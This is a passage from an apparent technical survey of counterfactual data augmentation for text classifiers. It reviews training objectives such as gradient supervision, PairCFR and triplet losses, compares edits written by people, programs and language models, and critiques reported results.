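| Training data | Revised reviews | Yelp | Film-review sentences | Food reviews | Twitter |
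|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92.3 | 94.9 | 79.4 | 95.2 | 73.0 |
| With simple word changes | 93.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 81.2 |
| With human label edits | 95.5 | 92.2 | 88.7 | 94.3 | 80.7 |

The simple changes did better than the label edits on all four new sources, although they were made without regard to which words mattered. Changes to the training texts that take much less work might therefore produce some of the improvement that researchers attribute to label edits. The result did not hold for sexism detection, where the simple method scored 37.7% on revised posts and the human edits scored 91.8%. The difference was much smaller on new posts, where the simple method scored 81.6% and the human edits 83.1%.

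*Enhancing Effectiveness and Robustness in a Low-Resource Regime via Decision-Boundary-aware Data Augmentation* (2024) tests a method related to counterfactual augmentation. The method generates texts close to the boundary between two labels and trains classifiers on them with intermediate labels, such as 60% positive. This made the classifiers more resistant to programs that search for word substitutions that change the prediction, including on film reviews. The paper attributes the gain to less overconfident predictions. Ordinary counterfactual edits may not have this effect, because their labels are all-or-nothing.

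*Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains models on automatically generated counterfactual explanations, which are changes to an input that would change the model's prediction. Accuracy on unaltered inputs stayed about the same. When an attacker altered the inputs in the most damaging direction, the models stayed fairly accurate, while the accuracy of some conventionally trained models fell almost to zero. However, the inputs were numerical, and the attacks changed them by small amounts. Such changes have no direct equivalent in text, because replacing even one word is a discrete change.

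## Training objectives that use the link between an original and its label-changing edit

In ordinary training on label-changing edits, developers shuffle the edits together with the originals and don't keep track of which edit belongs to which original. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, argue that this discards useful information, because the link between the two shows which change to the text changed the label.

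Suppose each text is a whole number from 1 to 100, and every text above an unknown cut-off is positive. If 37 is negative and 62 is positive, the cut-off could be in any of 25 places. But if 62 is also the smallest edit of 37 that makes it positive, the cut-off must lie between 61 and 62. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect mathematically for learners that choose which examples to ask about, and analyses how the choice of contrasting examples affects the number of examples a learner needs. Real edits are rarely the smallest possible, so the link between an original and its edit carries less information than in this example.

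A consistency penalty would be wrong for label counterfactuals, and simply reversing it would add little, since cross-entropy already pushes one prediction towards 0 and the other towards 1. *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension* (2021) describes an alternative for systems that answer questions about a passage. It normalises the scores of answers across closely contrasting questions, so that what matters is how each score compares with the others. For a positive review x₊ and its negative version x₋, a similar term would be

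−ln σ(g(x₊) − g(x₋))

where g is the logit. In a linear classifier, whatever the editor left unchanged cancels out of the difference, so this term depends only on the edited features.

### Matching the gradient to the edit

Teney and colleagues instead constrain the classifier's input gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. The input has to be a list of numbers, such as the average of the embeddings of a text's words. If d = x₊ − x₋ is the change from the negative text to the positive one, the gradient supervision loss is

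L_GS = 1 − (∇f(x) · d) / (‖∇f(x)‖ ‖d‖)

The loss L_GS is 0 when the gradient points in the same direction as the edit direction d, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ·L_GS. If the classifier outputs a single score for "positive", d has to point from the negative text to the positive one for both texts in a pair. Otherwise the two texts would require opposite gradients.

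For example, suppose two numbers describe each review: its opinion (−1 for bad, 1 for good) and its genre (−1 for horror, 1 for romance). An editor turns a negative horror review, (−1, −1), into a positive one, (1, −1), so d is (2, 0). Two classifiers fit this pair equally well:

| | Logit = 4·opinion + 3·genre + 3 | Logit = 4·opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Negative horror review (original) | −4 | −4 |
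| Positive horror review (edit) | 4 | 4 |
| Cross-entropy per text | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Input gradient | (4, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Gradient supervision loss | 0.2 | 0 |
| Negative romance review (new) | 2 | −4 |

The two classifiers have the same cross-entropy loss on the training data, but the second has a lower gradient supervision loss. The first gives the new negative romance review an 88% probability of being positive. With enough pairs from both genres, training with cross-entropy alone would also remove the weight on genre, so gradient supervision should help most when data are scarce.

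Teney and colleagues tested small classifiers on the film reviews and inference pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. The table gives accuracy on other sources, in per cent:

| Training | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 46.0 |
| Originals and edits | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
| With gradient supervision | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 46.8 |
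| With gradient supervision on random pairs | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 45.7 |

Each score comes from an ensemble of six copies of a classifier and has no measure of spread. The review test sets had 2,000 texts each, which gives a sampling error of 0.7 to 1.1 points, so the 0.8-point gain on Amazon could be due to chance. On MNLI, gradient supervision fully reversed the drop in score caused by adding the edits.

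Teney and colleagues used random pairs to test whether the true links matter. For sentiment, random pairs reduced accuracy on Amazon to near chance, which they take as confirmation that the links are valuable. But on MNLI, random pairs produced 3.3 points of the 4.4-point gain. Most of that gain may therefore come from constraining the gradient at all, whether or not the direction is right.

The sentiment result is also weaker evidence than it looks. That classifier was linear, so its gradient points the same way for every text. The average of d over all pairs is the average positive text minus the average negative text, however they are paired. The true links can therefore matter only because the loss ignores the length of d and so gives small and large edits equal weight. The collapse suggests that many random pairs joined two texts with the same label or went from positive to negative.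 A fairer test would have used random pairs that always went from negative to positive.

Gradient supervision also does not help a classifier learn robust features that editors leave unchanged. In a linear classifier, it turns the weights towards the edited features, which reinforces the problem Joshi and He identified, where the classifier neglects the unedited ones.

Erskine, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Gradient Alignment*, use a looser constraint, that the logit for a text's original label should fall as the text moves towards its edit. If D is the slope of that logit in the direction of the edit, the simplest version of their loss is max(0, D), which penalises only positive slopes. For text they used a smooth version, ln(1 + e^(10D)). In the two-dimensional example, D is −4 for both classifiers, so neither version would discourage the classifier that uses genre.

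Erskine and colleagues had mixed results on text. With 500 training articles from AG News, a collection of news stories on four topics, the smooth loss reached 75.3% or 77.8%, depending on which machine-written edits supplied the directions. Cross-entropy reached 69.1% and gradient supervision 71.0% or 70.3%. But with 500 film reviews, the smooth loss reached only 67.6%, compared with 75.4% for cross-entropy and 75.8% for gradient supervision. The cross-entropy scores are identical for both sets of AG News edits, so that baseline was evidently trained without the edits. The gain on AG News may therefore come from the information in the edits rather than the form of the loss. In separate tests on artificial two-dimensional data, they did include a control with twice as many labelled points, and their losses beat it on one of four problems.

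### Constraining what the edit leaves unchanged

Fan and colleagues set out to correct myopia, their name for a classifier's attention to edited features only. They add two constraints to the prediction loss:

L = L_P + α·L_IRM + β·L_OCD

The first constraint comes from invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in several environments. Fan and colleagues treat the originals as one environment and the edits as another. In each environment e, they multiply the classifier's output by a number ω and measure how quickly the loss R_e changes when ω is 1:

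L_IRM = Σ_e (dR_e/dω at ω = 1)²

In the invented film data, genre predicts sentiment correctly for 80% of the originals and 20% of the edits. Suppose a classifier uses only genre and gives every review a logit of 1 or −1. The slope is −0.07 on the originals, so more confidence would reduce the loss there. On the edits it is 0.53, and less confidence would reduce the loss. The penalty is the sum of the squared slopes, about 0.29. It would be zero if the classifier ignored genre and had the right level of confidence in both sets.

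Fan and colleagues justify this constraint by showing that a classifier trained on originals and one trained on partial edits make complementary mistakes. In the earlier linear example, where editors changed a quarter of the robust features, the cosine similarity to the ideal weights was 0.71 for the classifier trained without edits, 0.50 for the one trained with them, and 0.76 for the best weighted average of the two.

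The penalty favours features whose relation to the label is the same in originals and edits, rather than averaging the two classifiers. A robust feature that the edits leave unchanged does not have the same relation in both, and neither does genre. In Fan and colleagues' model, the first constraint should therefore suppress the features it is meant to recover.

The second constraint does use the link between the two texts. The final layer of a classifier compares the text's internal representation h with a vector for each label. Fan and colleagues split h into a part along the label vector, which determines the prediction, and a part at right angles to it, h⊥, which has no effect. They penalise the squared distance between these second parts for an original and its edit:

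L_OCD = ‖h⊥ − h̃⊥‖²

This penalty lets the predictions for an original and its edit differ, unlike a consistency penalty, and makes everything else agree. It discourages a classifier from using accidental differences between the two texts, but it does not directly make the classifier use robust features that both share.

The experiments were more encouraging than the theory. The table gives average accuracy on other sources after training on the human edits:

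| Classifier | Sentiment, originals | Sentiment, with edits | Sentiment, with constraints | NLI, originals | NLI, with edits | NLI, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.3 | 35.5 | 34.7 | 36.2 |
| BERT | 85.4 | 88.4 | 90.1 | 54.3 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| RoBERTa | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 72.7 |

The constraints raised every average by 1.2 to 3.7 points, but Fan and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs. The largest single gain was 5.9 points, for RoBERTa trained on one set of machine-written edits, where accuracy rose from 81.6% to 87.5%. RoBERTa reached 90.3% with no edits, so the constraints recovered only part of the accuracy lost by training on these poor edits.

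Removing either constraint lowered accuracy on sentiment in most cases. This does not show that the links matter, because the first constraint requires knowing only which texts are edits, not which original each one came from.

### Contrasting each text with its edit and with others

The method of Qiu and colleagues, PairCFR, puts each original in the same training batch as its edit and adds a contrastive loss. This loss moves the representations of texts with the same label together and those of texts with different labels apart. For text i, it is

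L_CL = −average over p of ln [ e^(s_ip/τ) / (e^(s_ip/τ) + Σ_n e^(s_in/τ)) ]

Here p runs over the other texts in the batch with the same label, n runs over those with a different label, and s is the cosine similarity between two representations. A lower temperature τ concentrates the loss on the most similar texts. The full objective is λ·L_CL + (1 − λ)·L_CE, where L_CE is the cross-entropy.

Suppose a batch holds eight pairs of reviews and τ is 0.3. One review has a similarity of 0.9 to its own edit, because they share most of their words, and 0.2 to each of the seven other reviews with the opposite label. The edit contributes e³, or 20.1, to the sum over n, while the other seven contribute 1.9 each. The edit therefore supplies about 60% of the force that separates the review from the opposite label.

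Qiu and colleagues base their claim that the method recovers unedited features on the other 40%. A review and its edit share those features, so only the edited features can separate them. The other seven reviews differ from the original review in many ways, so the classifier can also use unedited features to separate them from it. Too many ordinary reviews might outweigh the edit, and Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy rose with batch size at first, then levelled off or fell slightly.

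Their derivation shows that the loss can use unedited features, but not that it will favor robust ones over others such as genre, which is also unedited. If every editor leaves the same features unchanged, each of those features is equally common with both labels, so using one to separate a review from those with the opposite label would also separate it from reviews with the same label. The derivation also simplifies the loss by replacing cosine similarity with a dot product.

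Qiu and colleagues compared PairCFR with the other methods on the same human edits, averaging results over ten training runs for sentiment and seven for NLI. The classifiers trained without edits had the same number of training texts. The table gives average accuracy on texts from four other sources for sentiment, and on MNLI and three diagnostic tests for NLI. Sentence-BERT is a version of BERT trained to compare sentences.

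| Task and model | No edits | Edits, cross-entropy | Gradient supervision | Fan and colleagues' constraints | PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 85.4 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 87.1 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 89.0 | 89.9 |
| Sentiment, Sentence-BERT | 84.1 | 85.1 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| NLI, BERT | 52.4 | 52.7 | 54.2 | 54.8 | 55.6 |
| NLI, RoBERTa | 64.7 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.8 |
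| NLI, Sentence-BERT | 50.9 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 47.6 | 53.3 |

PairCFR had the best average in every row, 0.4 to 1.7 points above the next best method shown. The two older methods usually helped, but each had a row where it did worse than plain cross-entropy, and Fan and colleagues' constraints lowered Sentence-BERT's score on NLI by 4 points. Qiu and colleagues also tested T5, another language model, but four of the sentiment scores in its rows match RoBERTa scores exactly, including the spread. These are probably copying errors, so the table leaves T5 out.

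Some of the gains are small relative to the variation between runs. Compared with cross-entropy on the same edits, PairCFR raised BERT's accuracy on Amazon from 86.4% to 86.8%, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.7. The gain on the matched part of MNLI was clearer, from 58.5% to 60.5%, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 0.4. On Twitter, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 85.3% and varied less between runs, with the standard deviation falling from 2.7 to 0.4.

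A contrastive loss can help even without label-changing edits. One baseline applied it to unedited texts and averaged 86.4%, 89.5% and 85.5% on sentiment for the three models. For all three, it beat cross-entropy training with edits, and it came within half a point of PairCFR for RoBERTa and Sentence-BERT. But on NLI it scored 1.4 to 8.2 points below PairCFR.

For NLI, Qiu and colleagues left neutral examples out of the contrastive loss. Including them lowered BERT's average from 55.6% to 53.9%. They suggest that neutral pairs are too varied to share a pattern, since two sentences can be unrelated in countless ways.

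### How much the pairing contributes

PairCFR makes two changes, so Qiu and colleagues tested them separately. They trained with and without the contrastive loss, and either kept each original in a batch with its edits or shuffled all the texts:

| Task and model | Shuffled, cross-entropy | Paired, cross-entropy | Shuffled, both losses | Paired, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 86.3 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 87.7 |
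| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 87.6 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| Sentiment, Sentence-BERT | 85.1 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| NLI, BERT | 52.7 | 53.5 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| NLI, RoBERTa | 63.8 | 66.0 | 65.3 | 66.8 |
| NLI, Sentence-BERT | 51.6 | 51.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |

Roughly half of the total gain came from the contrastive loss on shuffled texts. A random batch of 16 reviews would include a given review's own edit less than 1% of the time, so almost none of this half came from the links between originals and edits. Pairing each original with its edit added another 0.4 to 1.4 points. Across these three models, the gain from pairing was statistically significant in 16 of 27 comparisons on individual test sets, without a correction for the number of comparisons.

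When cross-entropy is the only loss, pairing each original with its edit changes only the order in which the classifier sees the texts, so most of the gains were small. RoBERTa gained more on NLI, 2.2 points, but most of that came from a single diagnostic test that adds an irrelevant negation, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 54.4%.

Even in full PairCFR, the loss does not identify which of the opposite-label texts is the edit. Bae and colleagues build the link into the loss itself. They give each training text x two companions: x⁻, a label edit written by a GPT model, and x⁺, a copy with some unimportant words masked. To decide which words are unimportant, they remove one part of speech at a time and measure how much accuracy falls. They then add the triplet loss

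max(0, average of [d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻)] + m)

where d is now the distance between two representations. If the average distances are 0.3 to the masked copy and 0.5 to the edit, and the margin m is 1, the loss is 0.8. It reaches zero only when the edits are on average at least 1 further away than the masked copies.

With this loss, RoBERTa-large averaged 92.2% on four new sources of sentiment data, compared with 88.9% for ordinary training on human edits and 90.4% for simple random word changes. On two difficult subsets of MNLI it scored 74.1% and 74.9%, less than a point higher than with training on the originals alone. Each score is an average of three runs, reported without the spread.

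In a separate comparison, ordinary training on the GPT edits averaged 89.6% on new sentiment data and 68.8% on MNLI, while the full method averaged 92.2% and 74.5%. But the full method adds both the masked copies and the new loss. Bae and colleagues varied how they made the copies but did not try pairing each text with another text's edit, which would have shown how much the link contributes.

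## Who or what writes the counterfactuals

All of these training objectives depend on edits that change only the right thing. In their survey, Feder and colleagues describe three sources of such edits: people who rewrite texts by hand, programs that replace words using a list, and language models that rewrite whole texts.

| Source | Fluency | Coverage | Cost per edit | Risk of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
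| Word lists | Poor where other words must change too | Only the listed words | Almost nothing once the list exists | High where meaning depends on context, as in "That's so gay" |
| People | High | Whatever the editor notices | About $0.94 for the film and inference edits | Low if other people check the edits |
| Language models | High | Broad, but with favourite changes | Low before checking | Varies greatly with the task and model |

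Word lists work well for changes that involve only a few words, such as swapping pronouns. They are hard to adapt to other languages, as the example of the Spanish engineer shows.

### Edits that are hard to define

Some edits are difficult even for a fluent writer. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning a book review into a restaurant review while leaving "everything else" the same. The rating can stay unchanged, but a complaint that the plot drags has no exact counterpart in a restaurant review, so one editor might write about slow service and another about a dull menu.

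Their other example is rewriting American English as British English. "Colors" clearly becomes "colours", but whether "congress" becomes "parliament" depends on what the writer's country affects. If it affects only the wording, a British writer would still describe a vote in the American Congress, so "congress" should stay. If it also affects what people write about, the British version would be about a vote in Parliament.

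The choice of what to edit determines what a classifier learns to ignore. When trained with a consistency penalty on pairs that differ only in spelling, it learns to ignore spelling. If the pairs also swap one country's legislature for another's, it learns to ignore which country's politics a text describes. That might be harmless in a classifier that detects insults, but it would ruin one that sorts news by country. Feder and colleagues point out that if editors decide such cases by intuition, it is hard to tell what kind of robustness the edits provide.

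### Programs that reverse sentiment

The programs that Kaushik and colleagues tried in place of human editors were style transfer programs, which change one quality of a text, such as its sentiment, and try to preserve the rest. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent for all four, with training sets of equal size:

| Training reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals and human edits | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |
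| Originals and edits by a 2017 program | 78.4 | 79.2 | 84.7 |
| Originals and edits by a 2018 program | 61.8 | 62.7 | 77.1 |
| Originals and edits by a 2019 program | 77.2 | 72.5 | 84.5 |
| Originals and edits by a 2020 program | 71.3 | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| Originals only | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |

Human edits beat all four programs on all three sources, and they did the same for the three other classifiers in the experiment. In the figures Kaushik and colleagues report, machine edits did better than the same number of ordinary reviews in only 8 of 48 comparisons, none of them on Amazon, although the researchers write that this happened often. Four of the eight were for a Bi-LSTM on Twitter, where training on ordinary reviews gave 50.7%, about the same as guessing.

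### More varied edits

Wang and Culotta (2021) automated a simpler kind of edit. Their program finds words that probably determine the label, replaces them with antonyms and gives the edited copy the opposite label. This can turn "a great film" into "a terrible film", but it cannot produce subtler edits such as changing "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic".

Polyjuice (2021) is a version of the language model GPT-2 that makes a requested type of change, such as adding a negation or changing a quantity. It does not aim for a particular label, so someone has to label the results. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate by Polyjuice's creators that its edits leave the label unchanged 40% to 63% of the time, depending on the task. The edits can also be clumsy, as when a director who "continues to improve" becomes one who "continues to crap".

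Two projects in 2022 aimed for more variety. Howard and colleagues' *NeuroCounterfactuals* dropped the requirement that edits be small. *CORE* kept it but gave the language model real text to work with. For each film review, a program searches about 8 million sentences from other reviews for ones expressing the opposite opinion, and GPT-3 then rewrites the original using words from those sentences. People are still involved indirectly, because the search program was trained on the human edits of film reviews.

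The table gives the accuracy of DeBERTa trained on the IMDb reviews plus 1,700 further texts of different kinds:

| Added texts | Twitter | Film-review sentences | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 |
| Ordinary Amazon film reviews | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 |
| Human edits | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 |
| GPT-3 edits without the search | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-3 edits with the search | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 |

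The edits written with the search beat the same number of human edits on all three sources. The comparison with ordinary reviews is less convincing. Adding so few film reviews lowered accuracy on film-review sentences by a surprising 11 points, so something may have been wrong with those reviews or their labels.

HANS tests whether natural language inference classifiers mistake shared words for entailment. Adding about 9,500 CORE edits to the training data raised accuracy on HANS from 68.2% to 72.6%. Adding a similar number of new pairs from another dataset raised it to 70.9%, while adding GPT-3 edits made without the search lowered it to 64.4%. These gains are puzzling because a manual check of 100 edits per task found wrong labels in 41% of the film reviews and 40% of the inference pairs.

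### How often the label fails to change

Sen and colleagues compared human edits of sexist and hateful posts with edits by ChatGPT, Polyjuice and Flan-T5. They trained RoBERTa classifiers on sets of equal size and tested the classifiers on data from several new sources. Human edits gave the best average score for hate speech, while a mixture of human and machine edits did best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came fairly close to the human ones in performance, but those by Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly.

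Two of the researchers then labelled 100 edits by each program for each task, without seeing the originals. ChatGPT had failed to change the label in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits. Across all three programs, the failure rates were 57% for sexism and 70% for hate speech, so Polyjuice and Flan-T5 together failed about four times in five. One Flan-T5 edit, meant to make a claim about men and women harmless, changed "more willing to take risks" to "less willing".

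Programs also fail to produce counterfactuals for some texts. Polyjuice returned nothing for 553 of 1,244 sexist posts, and ChatGPT sometimes gave a stock refusal. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 produced no usable hate speech edits because of its safety training.

Nguyen and colleagues compared six language models with human editors. They measured how often an existing classifier gave an edit its intended label, in per cent:

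| Editor | Sentiment | Inference, premise edited | Inference, hypothesis edited | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.7 | 59.1 | 79.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4 | 94.0 | 57.1 | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.5 | 35.5 | 41.5 | 54.1 |
| Mistral 56B | 95.5 | 27.5 | 31.6 | 70.3 |

The classifier makes mistakes too, so these scores are not true success rates. The crowd workers' premise edits scored only 59.1%, even though other workers had checked their labels. The high sentiment scores also had a drawback, since most of the language models changed far more of each review than people did. Crowd workers' edits changed the equivalent of 14% of a review's words, compared with 29% for GPT-4 and 57% for Mistral 56B.

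Adding GPT-4's edits to the training data improved accuracy on sentiment but reduced it on inference, while human edits improved both. Accuracy on film reviews edited by experts rose from 86.3% to 89.1% with GPT-4's edits and to 92.0% with human edits. On ordinary inference pairs, human edits raised accuracy from 71.9% to 76.7%, while GPT-4's lowered it to 63.5% and Mistral 56B's to 48.7%. The baseline was not given extra texts to match the number of edits, so the larger training set could explain the gains but not the losses. Current language models are much stronger than these and probably fail less often.

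### What failed edits do to a classifier

Suppose a training set has as many edits as originals, all the originals are labelled correctly, and a fraction e of the edits get a new label although the opinion they express has not changed. Opinion and label then disagree in e/2 of all the texts, so the correlation between them falls from 1 to 1 − e.

For example, an editor might be asked to rewrite 100 negative reviews containing "awful" to make them positive. If 42 edits fail and keep the word, "awful" appears in 100 reviews labelled negative and 42 labelled positive. About 70% of the reviews containing "awful" are then labelled negative, down from 100%.

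Edits that fail to change the opinion still weaken spurious correlations, because an edited horror review is still about a horror film but has the opposite label from the original.

The earlier linear model shows the combined effect. With one robust and one spurious feature of equal strength, the least-squares weights are

w_r = 2(1 − e)/(4 − e²) and w_s = −e(1 − e)/(4 − e²)

| Edits that fail | Robust weight | Spurious weight | Accuracy if the spurious feature becomes uninformative | Accuracy if its association persists |
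|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits used | 0.33 | 0.33 | 76% | 92% |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 14% | 0.43 | −0.03 | 84% | 82% |
| 42% | 0.30 | −0.06 | 84% | 78% |
| 80% | 0.12 | −0.05 | 82% | 71% |

The spurious weight becomes slightly negative because both features of a failed edit still point to its old label. Accuracy on new data barely falls even when 42% of the edits fail, because it depends on the ratio of the two weights, not their size. This may partly explain why the edits in *CORE* helped despite their errors. Another reason is that they made up a small part of the training data, so only about 3% of all film-review labels were wrong.

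The model assumes unlimited data, but real classifiers have to detect the weakened correlation in a limited number of texts. The number they need grows roughly as 1/(1 − e)², so a failure rate of 42% about triples it. The model also assumes that edits fail equally often in both directions. If editors only try to make sexist posts harmless, every failure is a sexist post labelled harmless, which teaches the classifier to miss sexism.

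If developers discard failed edits but keep their seed examples in the training set, the originals outnumber the edits. A spurious feature then keeps e/(2 − e) of its association with the label, where e is the share of edits that fail. With e = 0.42, that is 27%. Developers can avoid this by also discarding those seeds or by retrying each failed edit until it works.

### Checking labels automatically

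The easiest way to check an edit is to run it through the classifier that the edits are supposed to improve, but this can reinforce the classifier's mistakes. In the invented film data, 80% of horror reviews are negative. A classifier that relied only on genre would label every edited horror review negative, raising the negative share of original and edited horror reviews combined to 90%.

Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, tested several ways of labelling Polyjuice's edits of film-review sentences. They used human labels for 100 edits and automatic labels for 900 more. The table gives RoBERTa's error rate in per cent on reviews from other sources:

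| How the other 900 edits got their labels | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits used | 9.2 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| Same label as the original, except for negations | 11.3 | 15.9 | 21.5 | 15.4 |
| Existing classifier | 9.3 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 15.5 |
| Pairwise classifier | 7.2 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| Pairwise classifier, with selected edits | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

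Labels from the existing classifier did not help. The pairwise classifier did better because it learned from the human-labelled edits which changes alter a label. It receives the original text with its label, the edited text, and the existing classifier's predictions for both. It can therefore learn that adding "supposed to be" usually reverses praise, even if the existing classifier still relies only on the word "amazing".

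To select useful edits, Balashankar and colleagues ran the pairwise classifier several times with random parts of the network switched off. They looked for edits with a high value of

H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half of the runs give a probability of 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each run on its own has an entropy of only 0.47, so the score is 0.53. If every run gives 0.5, the score is zero. The method therefore favours edits on which confident runs disagree over edits that are simply unclear.

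The final error rates were close to those of classifiers trained on 3,400 texts from each new source. All the versions with automatic labels used the same number of edits, so the comparison between labelling methods is fair. But the researchers did not include a baseline with 1,000 extra ordinary sentences. The result also depended on varied edits. When the researchers left one type of change out of training, the error rate on that type rose from about 2% to between 5% and 13%.

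A large language model can also judge the edits, but its accuracy depends on how the question is worded. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-4 human edits of inference pairs with deliberately wrong labels, and it accepted about 40% of the labels. It did better when it had to choose the label itself. GPT-4 also rated its own edits highest, which is a reason to use different models for writing and checking.

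Wang and colleagues' iFlip has a language model revise an edit repeatedly, using feedback that includes the classifier's confidence and the words that influenced its prediction. On average, the share of edits that changed the prediction was 57.8% higher than with five earlier methods. But an edit can change the prediction without changing the correct label, and training on that edit with the new prediction as its label would teach the classifier the error.

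### One method from start to finish

*Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DICT, a complete procedure for natural language inference. In one example, the premise "A woman wearing orange looking upward" contradicts the hypothesis "A woman gazes at her shoes". The aim is to edit the premise so that it entails the hypothesis.

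1. Find the words to change. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the originals gives each phrase in the premise an attention score, and the program picks the top three.
2. Write candidates. The program blanks out each phrase in turn, and the language model Qwen2.5 fills the gap in several ways to suit the new label. The final edit in this example has the woman "looking down at her orange high heels".
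3. Score the candidates. The score δ is the classifier's probability for the new label after the edit minus its probability before.
4. Improve the writer. The program pairs the best candidate for each phrase with a random one that scored below 0.7. About 25,000 such pairs train Qwen2.5 to prefer the kind of edit that scored higher.
5. Write again and filter. The improved model produces new edits, and the program keeps those with δ above 0.7.
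6. Retrain the classifier. The loss is ℓ(original) + λ·ℓ(edit), with λ at 0.4 or 0.6 so that the edits do not dominate.

With the larger of two Qwen models, DICT raised the F1 score on a set of ambiguous SNLI pairs from 58.3 to 64.9. Adding the human edits instead raised it to 61.3. On MNLI pairs from genres outside the training set, DICT raised the score from 87.0 to 89.3, and the human edits raised it to 87.1. The training sets in these comparisons differed in size. In the test on ambiguous pairs, DICT added 16,403 edits to 20,000 originals, the baseline added none, and there were far fewer human edits.

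The gain also depended on λ. With λ at 1, the SNLI score was only 60.9. The best score in this comparison equals the reported test score, so Zhang and colleagues may have chosen λ using the test data, which would exaggerate the improvement.

The same classifier picks the words, scores the edits and is then trained on them. The reported success rate of 82% is therefore partly circular, because it is the share of edits to which that classifier gave the intended label. The filter is also likely to reject correct edits that the classifier does not yet label correctly, which are the ones it could learn most from. If the classifier gives the new label a probability above 0.3 before the edit, no edit can raise it by the required 0.7, so the pairs on which the classifier is most uncertain contribute no edits.

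Attention may not be a good guide to the right words either. In the experiments that replaced training words with random ones, replacing the words that attention picked out did not have the same effect as replacing those that human editors had changed. *FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) also uses measures of word importance to guide a language model's edits.

### Finding spurious features automatically

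*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) first has a language model break each text into triples such as (their burger, feels, incredibly fresh). It uses several classifiers to find the important words, because different classifiers rely on different words. CoBA treats a word as a sign of the label if most of the classifiers find it important, and as spurious if only a few do. The language model rewrites the triples that contain signs of the label to fit the opposite label, and leaves those with spurious words unchanged. A program shuffles or deletes some of the other triples, and the language model then turns the triples back into text.

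The vote separates features that many classifiers rely on from those that few do, but a widely used feature can still be spurious. For example, classifiers trained on the same film reviews might all learn that "horror" is negative. CoBA would then edit the genre as if it expressed an opinion.

CoBA raised the AUROC (also called AUC) of a classifier trained on IMDb from 63.2% to 83.2% on film-review sentences and from 61.2% to 74.0% on Yelp. AugGPT, which rephrases texts without changing their labels, reached 83.0% and 71.6%, so most of the gain may come from more varied text. It is also unclear what these scores measure, because Jin and colleagues took one of the comparison scores from a benchmark of methods for detecting unfamiliar texts, which is a different task from classifying sentiment. They also acknowledge that they did not thoroughly check whether the rewritten triples were accurate.

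Confounder counterfactuals need a list of irrelevant features, and Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK automates the search for these features. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. Finally, it uses the test described earlier to check whether the classifier uses each pattern. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of sample texts, and tries again with feedback if a different model, Qwen3-32B, finds that the edit changed the correct label.

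The only pattern that neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it raised the odds of its associated label about tenfold.

On a large set of online comments, UNMASK found patterns for six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, although it had no access to those annotations. It missed "male" and "female". A simpler search for the single words most strongly associated with a label found only insults.

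Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to divide the original comments into groups, then retrained BERT's final layer on a balanced sample, without training on the edited texts. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used groups labelled by hand. When they replaced the language model's proposals with single words and kept the same statistical checks, worst-group accuracy reached 68.2%.

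An editor could use the same patterns to decide which properties to change, but the method can find only properties that a short piece of code can detect, such as a hospital's standard opening paragraph. It probably would not find a doctor's writing style.

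## Counterfactual pairs in the training of reward models

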